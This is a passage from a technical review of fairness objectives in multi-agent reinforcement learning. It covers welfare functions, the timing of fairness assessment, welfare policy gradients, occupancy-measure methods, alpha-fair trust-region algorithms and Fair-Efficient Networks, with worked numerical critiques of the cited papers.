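$$\tilde r = \phi(R_{\text{so far}} + r) - \phi(R_{\text{so far}}).$$

Over an episode, these changes add up to the welfare of the final returns, minus a constant, and an ordinary algorithm can maximize their sum. In the two-unit example with max-min welfare, the first unit gives a reward of 0 because the minimum stays at 0. The second gives a reward of 1 if it goes to the agent that has no unit yet, and 0 otherwise. If rewards are discounted, the state must also include the current power of $\gamma$.

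Siddique and colleagues state that this construction maximizes the welfare of expected returns, the measure they argue for, but their theorem shows that it maximizes expected welfare. The coin toss for a prize of 10 would score 0 under expected welfare and 5 under the welfare of expected returns. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges a similar mismatch in its version of deep Q-learning, which optimizes expected welfare as a lower bound on the intended objective. The paper's policy gradient algorithms optimize the intended objective directly.

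Fan and colleagues' algorithm tracks the discounted rewards each user has received so far. It adds each action's estimated future rewards to these and picks the action that gives the highest welfare. In two simulated environments, this gave higher expected Nash welfare than using the same learned estimates but ignoring past rewards. Siddique and colleagues found a similar benefit for Gini welfare in a simulation of sea otters and the abalones they eat. Adding accrued rewards to the state made the two populations more equal and raised welfare, on average over five training runs.

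A complete record becomes unwieldy when a system runs for years, because the accrued returns keep growing. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a memory in which older rewards count for less, so the totals stay bounded however long the system runs. For example, if rewards are at most 1 per step and the memory shrinks by a tenth at each step, no agent's total can exceed 10. The drawback is that an agent that received nothing for a long time gradually loses its claim to compensation.

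### Equality at each step or over the whole episode

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two plans for shipping 80,000 doses of vaccine to countries A and B. In the cheaper plan, A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and B gets 20,000 in each of the next two. In the other plan, both countries get 10,000 doses every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses either way, so every welfare function of the final totals gives the two plans the same value, even though the cheaper one leaves B with no vaccine for the first two months.

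The paper therefore makes the time of assessment part of the objective. *Long-term fairness* is assessed only at the end of the process, *periodic fairness* at regular intervals, and *anytime fairness* at every step. *Bounded fairness* is assessed when some event occurs, such as the delivery of another million doses. A second function combines the assessments into one score. For instance, it could take the smaller of the two countries' running totals at the end of each month and add up the four results. The cheaper plan then scores 0 + 0 + 20,000 + 40,000 = 60,000, and the even plan scores 100,000.

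It matters that these are running totals. In any productive step on the shared resource square, one agent gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 0, so an impartial function of each step's rewards scores a step of monopoly and a step of turn-taking the same. The rewards of a single step are equal only if nobody uses the resource. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* calls fairness judged one step at a time "myopic" or "instantaneous". *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* likewise criticizes many reward-shaping methods, which add extra rewards for desired behavior, for rewarding behavior that is fair at the moment and neglecting the episode as a whole.

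Assessing only the final returns favors long turns. With slots of 25 steps, one of which goes to the handover, each agent earns 240 over 1,000 steps. With slots of 250 steps, each earns 249 because the team loses fewer steps to handovers. Long turns give every agent a higher final total, but the last agent waits 750 steps for its first reward. After 100 steps, the returns are (24, 24, 24, 24) with short turns and (100, 0, 0, 0) with long ones.

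Those totals are undiscounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a turn that starts 750 steps later is worth less than a thousandth as much, so discounted returns are extremely unequal when turns are long. Even with short turns, the fourth agent's discounted return is 47% of the first agent's. A designer who picks a discount factor to make training stable is therefore also deciding how much waiting counts as unfair.

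### The agents and the people they serve

Equality among agents is a sensible goal if each agent represents somebody. In many systems, though, the agents are tools, and none of them represents a particular person affected by the system. Fan and colleagues imagine a delivery company whose learning agent maximizes completed deliveries and neglects some districts. When the engineers increase the reward for deliveries to those districts, the agent neglects others instead. The users are the customers, and it makes no difference to them how the work is divided among vans.

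Equal returns for agents can mean unequal returns for users. Suppose one agent serves four users and another serves one, and each agent's return is the total its users receive. If both agents have a return of 8, the four users get 2 each on average and the single user gets 8.

One agent can also serve all the users. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* trains one controller for the traffic lights at an intersection of four roads, and another that divides bandwidth among 16 computers. In both cases, the welfare function takes a list with one entry per user, as it would for a team with one user per agent. Results about memory and averaging from research on single agents with several objectives therefore apply to teams under central control.

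The number of entries on the list also affects how strongly the objective favors the worst-off. The paper halves the Gini weight from each rank to the next, so with four roads, the worst-off counts 8 times as much as the best-off. With 16 computers, the worst-off counts 32,768 times as much.

Whether an entry stands for a road or a driver can matter even more. The traffic controller adds up waiting times by road. If 100 drivers on a busy road wait one minute each and 10 drivers on a quiet road wait ten minutes each, both roads total 100 minutes and the objective treats them as equal, even though each driver on the quiet road waits ten times as long.

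### When the same agent always comes last

Impartial welfare functions and inequality indices do not depend on which agent gets which return. Suppose that in each of two teams, three agents get returns of 6, 4 and 2 in every episode. In the first team, agent 3 always gets 2, while in the second, the agents take turns getting each return. If a researcher calculates the coefficient of variation for each episode and averages the results, both teams have the same score.

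The difference appears if the researcher averages each agent's returns over episodes before applying the welfare function. The averages are (6, 4, 2) for the first team and (4, 4, 4) for the second. Applying the function to these averages again gives the welfare of expected returns, which identifies a permanent loser even when the function is impartial. The averages must come from one trained policy, because averaging over training runs makes the agents look equal if every run ends in a monopoly but a different agent wins each time.

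Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, a paper for the 2026 AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, object more broadly that a single number conflates who is badly off with how much is wrong. They require every agent's return to lie within a tolerance band around the team's mean $\bar R$. An agent's *excess* is its distance outside that band:

$$e_i = \max\big(0,\; |R_i - \bar R| - \tau \bar R\big),$$

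where $\tau$ sets the width of the band. If the returns are (8, 4, 4, 0) and $\tau$ is 0.25, the band runs from 3 to 5, and agents 1 and 4 each have an excess of 3. The paper records which agents are outside the band and how the excess is spread among them. It then summarizes the result as the *Minimum Reallocation of Excess* (MRE), the smallest amount of excess that would have to move for all agents to have the same excess:

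$$\text{MRE} = \tfrac12 \sum_i |e_i - \bar e|,$$

where $\bar e$ is the mean excess. In the example, MRE is 3.

The formula is seriously flawed because it treats excess above and below the band alike, so it is zero whenever all agents are equally far from the mean. Two agents are always equally far from their mean, so MRE is zero even for (10, 0). It is also zero for (10, 10, 0, 0). Moving 2 units from the first agent to the third gives (8, 10, 2, 0) and raises MRE to 2, although the transfer makes the outcome fairer by the Pigou-Dalton principle. The paper claims that MRE respects this principle, but that is true only for transfers of excess, not of returns. Nguyen and colleagues do suggest splitting the measure into parts above and below the mean, which would help.

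MRE also doesn't depend on the agents' identities. Swapping two agents' returns leaves it unchanged, so the team where agent 3 always comes last has the same expected MRE as the team whose agents take turns coming last. The separate record of which agents are outside the band does include their identities.

The paper trains agents to maximize total return while keeping expected MRE within a budget $\varepsilon$. Each agent's learning signal is its usual advantage minus a multiplier $\lambda$ times an equity term. At regular intervals, training raises $\lambda$ if MRE divided by the number of agents is above $\varepsilon$, and lowers it otherwise, though never below zero. For centralized training, the equity term can be the team's MRE. Fully decentralized learners instead use each agent's own excess divided by the number of agents outside the band, so the penalty falls only on those agents.

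Nguyen and colleagues added this constraint to four existing methods and tested them on the shared resource square. COMA and WQMIX are general methods for teams, while FEN, from Jiang and Lu, and SOTO, from Zimmer and colleagues, are designed for fairness. The table gives averages over 100 runs with centralized training. "Use" is the share of time that some agent uses the resource, and the next two columns give the shares of the agents with the least and the most.

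| Method | Use | Lowest share | Highest share | CV | MRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.43 | 17.58 |
| COMA with constraint | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 10.46 |
| FEN | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.04 | 10.90 |
| FEN with constraint | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 7.43 |
| SOTO (alpha-fairness) | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 21.19 |
| SOTO with constraint | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.44 | 17.90 |
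| WQMIX | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| WQMIX with constraint | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 9.08 |

For COMA, FEN and SOTO, the constraint reduced both MRE and CV with little or no loss of utilization. The outcomes were still far from equal. In the best case, FEN with the constraint, one agent had 0.52 and another had 0.05, whereas equal shares would have been about 0.235 each.

With WQMIX, use and inequality were both much higher with the constraint than without it, and the lowest share fell from 0.06 to 0.03. It is unclear what the constraint contributed to this change, which the paper presents as a move to a more productive regime. MRE was already close to zero without the constraint, and according to the paper, the method reduces to ordinary training when the budget is not exceeded.

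## Training with a central view of all returns

Learning a policy that scores well on the chosen welfare function is easiest when one program has access to every agent's rewards, as in a simulator. The program can calculate how much an extra unit of each agent's return would add to welfare, and use these amounts as weights in an ordinary policy gradient method.

### The welfare policy gradient

Suppose the joint policy has parameters $\theta$ and the aim is to maximize the welfare of expected returns, $\phi(J_1, \ldots, J_N)$. By the chain rule,

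$$\nabla_\theta\, \phi = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \nabla_\theta J_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial J_i}.$$

The slope $w_i$ is the same for every state and action, and $\nabla_\theta J_i$ is the usual policy gradient for agent $i$'s return. Together they give

$$\nabla_\theta\, \phi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i A_i(s,a)\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that the team encounters, with later steps discounted. Under the total-return objective, every $w_i$ is 1. A fair objective changes only the weights:

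- **Alpha-fairness:** $w_i = J_i^{-\alpha}$.
- **Generalized Gini welfare:** $w_i$ is the weight that belongs to agent $i$'s current rank.
- **Max-min welfare:** $w_i$ is 1 for the worst-off agent and 0 for the others.

Ju and colleagues derive the gradients for alpha-fairness and max-min welfare. The Gini weights follow from the definition in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*.

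Suppose the team currently follows policy A, with returns of (12, 6, 1), and tries a joint action with advantages of (+2, −0.5, −0.5). The action helps agent 1, which already has the highest return, and lowers the other two agents' returns by half a unit each. The table shows the weighted advantage under each welfare function.

| Welfare function | Weights of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Weighted advantage |
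|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1, 1, 1 | +1 |
| Gini welfare | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | −0.125 |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.29, 0.41, 1 | −0.127 |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 1$ | 1/12, 1/6, 1 | −0.417 |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 2$ | 1/144, 1/36, 1 | −0.5 |
| Max-min | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5 |

Only the sum reinforces the action. For alpha-fairness, the sign changes at an $\alpha$ of about 0.4.

At policy C, by contrast, everyone has 4.5, so alpha-fairness gives all agents the same weight and the action becomes more likely at every $\alpha$, as it does under the sum. Gini welfare has a kink at C, so agent 1's gain counts for 1/8 and the others' losses for 1/2 and 1/4. The weighted advantage is again −0.125. But a program that breaks ties by agent number might give agent 1 the weight of 1/2, which would make the weighted advantage about +0.81 and move the update in the wrong direction. Agent 1 would then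 rank highest, so the next update would reverse the change. Training with Gini welfare therefore tends to hover around a tie instead of settling on it.

The weights are valid only near the policy for which the program calculated them. At A with $\alpha = 1$, they are 1/12, 1/6 and 1. If the program kept these weights while searching for the best policy, A would score 3, B about 5.42 and C about 5.63, so it would move to C. At C all the weights are equal, so it would move back to A, which has the largest total. It would alternate between A and C and never choose B, the policy that proportional fairness ranks first. Training must therefore move in small steps and recalculate the weights after each one. Between recalculations, the weighted sum of rewards is an ordinary reward, so methods that fail on the welfare function work for a single update.

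### Solving a small, known environment exactly

A gradient step improves the current policy but doesn't measure how far that policy is from the best one. For small environments, Ju and colleagues find the best policy directly. In their model, a central controller chooses every agent's action, and each episode has a fixed length of $H$ steps.

Optimizing a policy directly is difficult because its probabilities multiply. For example, a truck might drive to depot X or depot Y and, at Y, load goods for village 1 or village 2. If it drives to Y with probability $p$ and then loads for village 1 with probability $u$, that village's expected return depends on $pu$. Objectives with such products are generally not concave, so standard convex solvers can't handle them.

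Ju and colleagues replace these probabilities with an *occupancy measure*. For each step $h$, state $s$ and action $a$, $q_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the environment is in state $s$ at step $h$ and the controller takes action $a$. In the example, one number now stands for "the truck is at Y and loads for village 1". Every agent's expected return becomes a linear function of these numbers:

$$J_i = \sum_{h,s,a} r_{h,i}(s,a)\, q_h(s,a).$$

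The probabilities of each state and action must be achievable in the environment. At the first step, the probability of being in each state must equal the probability of starting there. At every later step, it must equal the total probability of arriving there from the step before. These conditions are linear, and maximizing a concave welfare function under linear conditions is a convex problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The solution also gives the policy. For example, if at some step the controller is in a state with probability 0.4, and is in that state and takes a certain action with probability 0.1, then the policy takes that action a quarter of the time in that state.

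The method works for alpha-fairness and max-min welfare, and it would work for Gini welfare, which is also concave. It is limited by the size of the occupancy measure, which has one entry for each combination of state, joint action and step. On the shared resource square, four agents can stand on the 5×5 grid in 303,600 ways. With 625 joint actions and 1,000 steps, the occupancy measure has about 190 billion entries. Ju and colleagues' simulation has two states, two actions and three steps, so its occupancy measure has 12 entries.

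The guarantee also requires central control. A controller can toss one coin to decide whether agent 1 or agent 2 goes to the resource, but agents that each toss their own coin will sometimes both go and sometimes both stay. With independent agents, mixing two achievable sets of occupancy measures may produce a set they cannot achieve, so the problem is no longer convex.

### Learning an unknown environment

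Usually the controller doesn't know the rewards or the probabilities of moving between states, and can only observe what happens after it acts. For this case, Ju and colleagues use a standard principle called optimism, in which the controller assumes the more favorable possibility wherever the data are inconclusive.

Before each episode, the controller estimates the rewards and transition probabilities by averaging its past observations, and calculates a margin of error for each estimate. The margin for a reward shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations halve it. The controller adds the full margin to every estimated reward, then solves for the occupancy measure with the highest welfare, allowing any transition probabilities within their margins. It follows the resulting policy for one episode and adds the new observations to its data.

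If the transition probabilities were left free, the problem would again contain a product of two unknowns, the probability of a transition and the occupancy of the state it starts from. Ju and colleagues avoid this by treating the product as a single unknown, $z_h(s,a,s')$, the probability of being in $s$, taking $a$ and arriving in $s'$. The margins of error then become linear conditions on $z$, and the problem stays convex.

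Optimism makes the controller explore. An action it has rarely tried has a wide margin, so it looks attractive. Trying the action narrows the margin, and if the action turns out to be poor, later policies drop it.

Ju and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the difference in welfare between the best policy and the one used, added up over $K$ episodes. With high probability, the part that grows fastest with $K$ is at most on the order of

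$$C_F\, H^2 N S \sqrt{A K},$$

ignoring logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $N$ the number of agents. Average regret per episode therefore falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$, and the controller needs about four times as many episodes to halve the bound.

The constant $C_F$ depends on how steep the welfare function can get. For alpha-fairness, it is $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the lowest return any agent can have. The proof requires $\varepsilon$ to be above zero and assumes that no reward exceeds 1. Max-min welfare doesn't need a lower limit on returns because its slope is never more than 1.

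Ju and colleagues remark that $C_F$ decreases as $\alpha$ rises, but this is true only if $\varepsilon$ is above 1. In their simulation, the lowest possible reward is 0.1 per step, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and $C_F$ rises with $\alpha$, from about 3.3 at $\alpha = 1$ to 11 at $\alpha = 2$ and 412 at $\alpha = 5$. The bounds are also hard to compare because regret is in different units at different values of $\alpha$.

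To get a single good policy from training, the controller can pick one of its $K$ policies at random at the start of each episode. Because welfare is concave and applies to expected returns, the mixture's welfare is at least the average of the policies' welfare. The paper states that the number of episodes needed to come within a given distance of the best welfare is proportional to $C_F$. However, the leading term of its regret bound implies that the number grows with the square of $C_F$, so a high $\alpha$ requires more episodes than the stated result suggests.

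In the simulation, the controller's policies came very close to the optimum after about 550 episodes for max-min, proportional and alpha-fairness objectives. The results are averages over ten runs in a randomly generated environment with two agents. They support the theory but are weak evidence of how the method would perform on realistic problems.

### Recorded data and neural networks

Sometimes a controller can't experiment and must learn from records of past behavior. For this offline case, Ju and colleagues subtract the margins of error from the estimated rewards, so that the policy avoids actions about which little is known. The loss of welfare is at most $2 N C_F$ times the total uncertainty that the best fair policy would encounter during an episode, so the guarantee is strong only if the records cover the situations that policy would lead to.

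That can be a problem when the records come from an unfair system. If the old policy almost never served agent 3, there are few records of what happens when a policy serves that agent, and the margins are widest for the actions that do so. The method also requires every agent's estimated return to stay above $\varepsilon$ after the subtraction, which Ju and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when the data are uncertain.

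In environments with too many states to list, the policy is a neural network trained with the welfare policy gradient. The program runs a batch of episodes under the current policy and averages each agent's returns to estimate $J_i$. It then calculates the agents' weights in the welfare gradient and updates the policy once. For max-min welfare, the update uses only the returns of the agent with the lowest average in the batch.

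Ju and colleagues call these gradient estimates unbiased, meaning only that the estimates approach the true gradient as batches get larger. In small batches, a weight such as $1/J_i$ is too high on average. For example, if an agent's true return is 1 and its estimated return is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the average weight is about 1.33 instead of 1.

In the same tiny simulation, the policy gradient method came close to the optimum within 1,000 updates of 20 episodes each, or up to 20,000 episodes, compared with 550 for the optimistic method. Ju and colleagues don't analyze how fast the gradient method converges or whether it always finds the best policy.

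### Separate policies and trust regions

The methods described so far train one controller. Xu and colleagues instead train a separate policy for each agent and guarantee that welfare never falls from one update to the next. They build on Heterogeneous-Agent Trust Region Learning, a method for agents that have different policies and share one reward.

A *trust region* limits how much a policy may change in a single update. This is necessary because advantages describe the current policy, and if the policy changes a lot, the team reaches different states and the old advantages no longer apply. The change is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as their probabilities become more different.

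Xu and colleagues' objective is alpha-fairness applied to the returns expected from each starting state $s_0$, averaged over starting states. They add a small constant $\nu$ to each return to keep it above zero. The shared learning signal is the *fair advantage*,

$$A_F(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A_i(s,a)}{\big(\nu + V_i(s_0)\big)^{\alpha}}.$$

This is the weighted advantage from the table above, apart from $\nu$. At every step, the weights use the return expected from the start of the episode, so the state must record where the episode began.

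The agents update their policies one at a time so that each can account for the updates before it. For example, suppose two robots are waiting on either side of a narrow door. The fair advantage is +1 if one goes and −2 if both go, because they collide. Each robot would improve the outcome by going if the other waited, so if both update at once, both may learn to go. In sequential updates, the first robot learns to go. If the second also went, the fair advantage would change from +1 to −2, a contribution of −3, so it continues to wait.

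The fair advantage of any joint action splits into contributions of this kind, one per agent. Each contribution measures what an agent's action adds, given the actions of the agents before it in the order and the old policies of those after it. Xu and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on the change in welfare $W$ when the joint policy changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$:

$$W(\pi') - W(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_{m=1}^{N} \big( L_m - C\, D_m \big).$$

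Here $L_m$ is the expected contribution of the $m$-th agent in the order, and $D_m$ is the largest KL divergence between its old and new policies in any state. Each agent chooses the new policy that maximizes its own term. Keeping the old policy would make the term zero, so no term is negative and welfare can't fall.

The constant $C$ determines how cautious the updates must be:

$$C = \frac{4N\alpha\, \nu^{-1-\alpha} A_{\max}^2 }{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4N\gamma\, \nu^{-\alpha} A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

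where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage of any agent in either direction. With three agents, $\gamma = 0.99$, $A_{\max} = 1$ and the value of $\nu$ used in the experiments, 0.1, $C$ is about 119,000 for the plain sum. It rises to 13 million at $\alpha = 1$ and 252 million at $\alpha = 2$. Updates that obey the bound would be far too small to be useful, so the practical versions replace it with a fixed limit.

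The order of the agents is random in each round. Xu and colleagues prove that if every order has some chance of occurring, welfare converges and the joint policies approach Nash equilibria of the shared objective. The printed proof uses an inequality that averages over the states visited under the old policy, although the derivation requires those visited under the new one. This inequality is not true in general, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. At the limit, no change to one agent's action probabilities has a positive expected fair advantage in any state the team can reach, so it doesn't matter which states are averaged over.

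An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. Suppose a crate is so heavy that two agents must push it together, and an agent pushing alone only wastes effort. If neither pushes, neither can improve the result alone, so the sequential updates may never reach the better policy in which both push. The proof guarantees steady improvement, but not the fairest possible policy.

The theoretical guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, every policy must keep a small probability of taking each action, and all rewards must be positive and bounded. Waiting times and other quantities to be minimized don't qualify unless the designer converts them into positive rewards. Every agent must also observe the full state, which Xu and colleagues say is rare in practice. They suggest recurrent networks, which have a memory of earlier observations,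 as an approximation without the guarantee.

### The practical algorithms and their tests

Xu and colleagues turn the method into two algorithms. *Alpha-fair HATRPO* limits the average KL divergence of each agent's update to a fixed value $\delta$. *Alpha-fair HAPPO* is simpler and has no explicit limit on divergence. It removes the incentive to change the probability of an action by more than a set percentage, such as 10%, in one round. In both algorithms, a round of training goes as follows:

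1. The agents act together for a batch of episodes.
2. A separate critic for each agent estimates its expected return and its advantages.
3. The program combines these estimates into the fair advantage and draws a random order.
4. The first agent in the order updates its policy using the fair advantage.
5. For the next agent, the program reweights the data to reflect the change. If the first agent is now 1.2 times as likely to take a certain action, experiences in which it took that action count 1.2 times as much. This continues until every agent has updated.
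6. The critics learn from the returns in the batch.

Xu and colleagues tested both algorithms at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1 and 1.5 in two simulated games with episodes of 500 steps. In Common Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so agents that pick too greedily destroy the supply. In CleanUp, apples grow only if the river is clean enough, and cleaning takes time that an agent could spend picking. In both games, an agent can "zap" another to move it to a random place.

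The comparison methods were ordinary HATRPO and HAPPO, which maximize the total return, and Fair MAPPO. Fair MAPPO comes from an earlier paper by the same team, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, and pursues proportional fairness but does not guarantee steady improvement. The two main measures were the total number of apples eaten and the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns.

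In Common Harvest, the fair algorithms seemed to collect slightly more apples than the versions trained on the total return, and they shared them more equally. A higher $\alpha$ generally made outcomes more equal, except for HAPPO at $\alpha = 1.5$. Fair MAPPO matched alpha-fair HATRPO in both apples collected and equality. It collected more apples than alpha-fair HAPPO but shared them less equally. All the methods learned to keep the apples growing until the end of the episode. Zapping almost disappeared except under ordinary HAPPO and alpha-fair HAPPO at $\alpha = 0.5$.

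In CleanUp, a higher $\alpha$ again led to more equal returns, but the fair algorithms collected hardly any more apples than ordinary HATRPO and HAPPO. Xu and colleagues write that Fair MAPPO seems to do better than their own algorithms in this game. Alpha-fair HAPPO at $\alpha = 1.5$ had trouble learning, with sharp drops in the number of apples during training.

These results are weak evidence for the practical value of the theory. The older method without the guarantee did as well or better in several comparisons. Xu and colleagues don't report how many independent runs they made. The shaded bands on their learning curves show the highest and lowest values within a moving window of 100 points, not the variation between runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

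The fair objective also produced more apples than the objective that rewards only apples. This is odd because no policy can collect more apples than the one that maximizes the total, so the ordinary versions must not have reached that maximum. If the difference is real, the fair weights helped the agents learn, possibly by giving agents that are falling behind more influence on the updates, so that more of the team learns to contribute.

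### Why training becomes unstable at high alpha

At $\alpha = 2$, agent 3 in policy A has 144 times the weight of agent 1. The designer intends this, but it also magnifies any error in agent 3's estimates. The table shows agent 3's share of the noise in the fair advantage, assuming the errors in the three agents' advantages are independent and equally large.

| $\alpha$ | Weight of agent 3 relative to agent 1 | Share of the noise from agent 3 |
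|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 12 | 97% |
| 1.5 | 42 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 144 | 99.9% |

The problem is worst when nothing the team does can help the worst-off agent. If agent 3 gets a return of 1 whatever happens, its true advantage is always zero, but a critic will rarely estimate exactly zero. The team then learns mostly from noise in these estimates. At $\alpha = 2$, an error of 0.1 in agent 3's advantage affects the update as much as a real gain of 14.4 for agent 1, which is more than agent 1's whole return.

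Errors in the estimated returns also matter because the weights depend on them. If the critic estimates agent 3's return as 0.5 instead of 1, its weight at $\alpha = 2$ rises from 1 to 4. The same half-unit error for agent 1 changes its weight by less than a tenth. Early in training, when some agents have earned nothing, only the constant $\nu$ keeps the weights finite. With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, an agent with a return of 0 has about 1,000 times the weight of an agent with a return of 10.

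Xu and colleagues observed this kind of failure when $\alpha$ was above 1, with performance falling significantly. They explain that the terms for the better-off agents vanish from the fair advantage, which makes training highly sensitive to the "worst learners". If those agents explore poorly or get stuck, the gradients become volatile.

The trouble may start near $\alpha = 1$ because of how estimation errors grow with returns. Agents with larger returns probably also have larger errors. If an agent's error is proportional to its return, its contribution to the noise is proportional to $J_i^{-\alpha} \times J_i = J_i^{1-\alpha}$. All agents then contribute equally at $\alpha = 1$, while those with the largest returns contribute the most below 1 and those with the smallest returns contribute the most above it.

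Xu and colleagues make each update smaller, which they say partially solves the problem. For alpha-fair HATRPO at $\alpha = 1.5$ in CleanUp, they set the limit $\delta$ to 0.0005, a tenth of the value used at lower $\alpha$. This makes sense because HATRPO scales its steps to the limit regardless of the learning signal's strength, so a mostly noisy signal produces a step as large as a reliable one. A smaller limit reduces the damage from each bad step and leaves more time for errors to average out, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and it slows learning for the whole team. For future work, they suggest encouraging more exploration, or adjusting the limits so that the best learners pause while the worst improve.

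A designer can also avoid extreme weights by choosing a different welfare function. Among the three example policies, alpha-fairness selects the equal returns of policy C only if $\alpha$ is above 8. At $\alpha = 9$, agent 3 would have about five billion times the weight of agent 1 when training starts from A. Generalized Gini welfare with weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.09 also selects C, but agent 3 never has more than about 11 times the weight of agent 1. Gini weights can still change abruptly when two agents swap ranks, but an error in an agent's estimated return affects them only if it changes the ranking.

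## Fair-Efficient Networks: a fairness reward each agent can compute for itself

The weights in the welfare gradient depend on every agent's return, so agents without a central trainer can't calculate them from their own experience. In Jiang and Lu's *Fair-Efficient Network* (FEN), an agent needs to know only one number about the rest of the team, the team's mean earnings. Each agent combines this mean with its own earnings into a reward and learns on its own to maximize that reward. Many later papers on fairness in teams compare their methods with FEN.

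### The fair-efficient reward

An agent's *utility* $u_i$ in this method is its average reward per step since the start of the episode, without discounting, and $\bar u$ is the mean utility of the team. Jiang and Lu measure unfairness by the coefficient of variation (CV) of the utilities. No agent can minimize the CV alone, since it depends on what everyone does. Its square, however, is a sum with one term per agent, $(u_i - \bar u)^2/\bar u^2$, divided by $N-1$. If an agent has little influence on $\bar u$, all it can do for equality is to make its own term smaller. The *fair-efficient reward* therefore combines the agent's distance from the mean with the mean itself:

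$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u / c}{\epsilon + \left| u_i/\bar u - 1 \right|}.$$

Here $c$ is the largest reward an agent can get in one step, so the numerator measures how well the team uses its resources. The constant $\epsilon$ is 0.1 in the experiments.

Suppose four agents have utilities of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and $c = 1$. The mean is 0.225. The richest agent is 78% above it and gets a reward of $0.225/(0.1 + 0.78)$, or about 0.26. The middle two are 11% below the mean and get 1.07 each, while the poorest is 56% below and gets 0.34. If all four had a utility of 0.225, each would get a reward of 2.25.

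The formula penalizes an agent for above-average utility as well as for shortfalls. Only the agent holding the shared resource square can make the outcome more equal, so it needs a reason to leave. Under a monopoly with utilities of (1, 0, 0, 0), the holder's reward is 0.08 and the others each get 0.23. If the formula penalized only shortfalls, the holder would get 2.5, the same as it gets from equal turns without handover costs.

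Because utilities are averages up to the current step, the reward also depends on how long agents wait for their turns. After 100 steps, every agent's reward is 2.4 if turns last 25 steps, but if turns last 250 steps, the rewards are still as low as under a monopoly.

Jiang and Lu introduce $\epsilon$ only to keep the denominator above zero, but it also determines how much total return the agents will give up for equality. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, an agent 10% away from the mean gets half the reward of an agent at the mean, so $\bar u$ would have to double to make up the difference. The table shows the rewards of agents 1, 2 and 3 under the example policies A, B and C, with their returns as utilities and $c = 12$.

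| Policy | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A = (12, 6, 1) | 0.53, 3.46, 0.56 | 0.28, 0.50, 0.29 |
| B = (7, 5, 4) | 1.08, 2.74, 1.27 | 0.34, 0.42, 0.36 |
| C = (4.5, 4.5, 4.5) | 3.75, 3.75, 3.75 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.38 |

At $\epsilon = 0.1$, every agent does best under C, the policy with the smallest total. At $\epsilon = 1$, agents 1 and 3 still do best under C, but agent 2 does best under A, where it is close to a high mean. The fair-efficient reward can therefore give agents conflicting rankings of joint policies, whereas a welfare function gives the whole team one ranking.

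### The controller and its sub-policies

A single policy has trouble learning from this reward. Whether an agent should step onto the resource square depends on whether it is ahead of or behind the others, so the same view of the grid can require opposite actions. The reward also changes slowly, because one step has little effect on an average over hundreds of steps.

FEN therefore separates choosing what to pursue from choosing individual actions. Each agent has a *controller* and four *sub-policies*, which it trains with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard policy gradient method. The controller selects a sub-policy, which chooses the agent's actions for the next $T$ steps. After those steps, the controller receives the fair-efficient reward and selects again. $T$ is 25 in the shared-resource task and 50 in the other two experiments.

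One sub-policy is selfish: it learns from the rewards of the environment alone. The other three learn from neither those rewards nor the fair-efficient reward. At each step, sub-policy $z$ instead receives

$$\tilde r = \log p(z \mid o),$$

where $p(z \mid o)$ is the probability that the controller would select $z$ on the current observation $o$. This reward is −2.3 where the probability is 0.1 and −0.1 where it is 0.9. Each sub-policy thus learns to move to places where the controller is likely to select it.

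Jiang and Lu derive this reward from two aims. The sub-policies should differ from one another, to give the controller a real choice, and each should otherwise act as randomly as possible, to explore. The first aim calls for high *mutual information* between the sub-policy $Z$ and the observation $O$, meaning that observations reveal a lot about which sub-policy is active. The second calls for high *entropy*, or randomness, of the actions $A$. The objective is

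$$I(Z;O) + H(A \mid O) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid O) + H(A \mid O).$$

The paper drops $H(Z)$, the overall variety of the controller's selections, on the grounds that it depends only on the controller. The remaining term, $-H(Z \mid O)$, is the average of $\log p(z \mid o)$, which gives the reward above.

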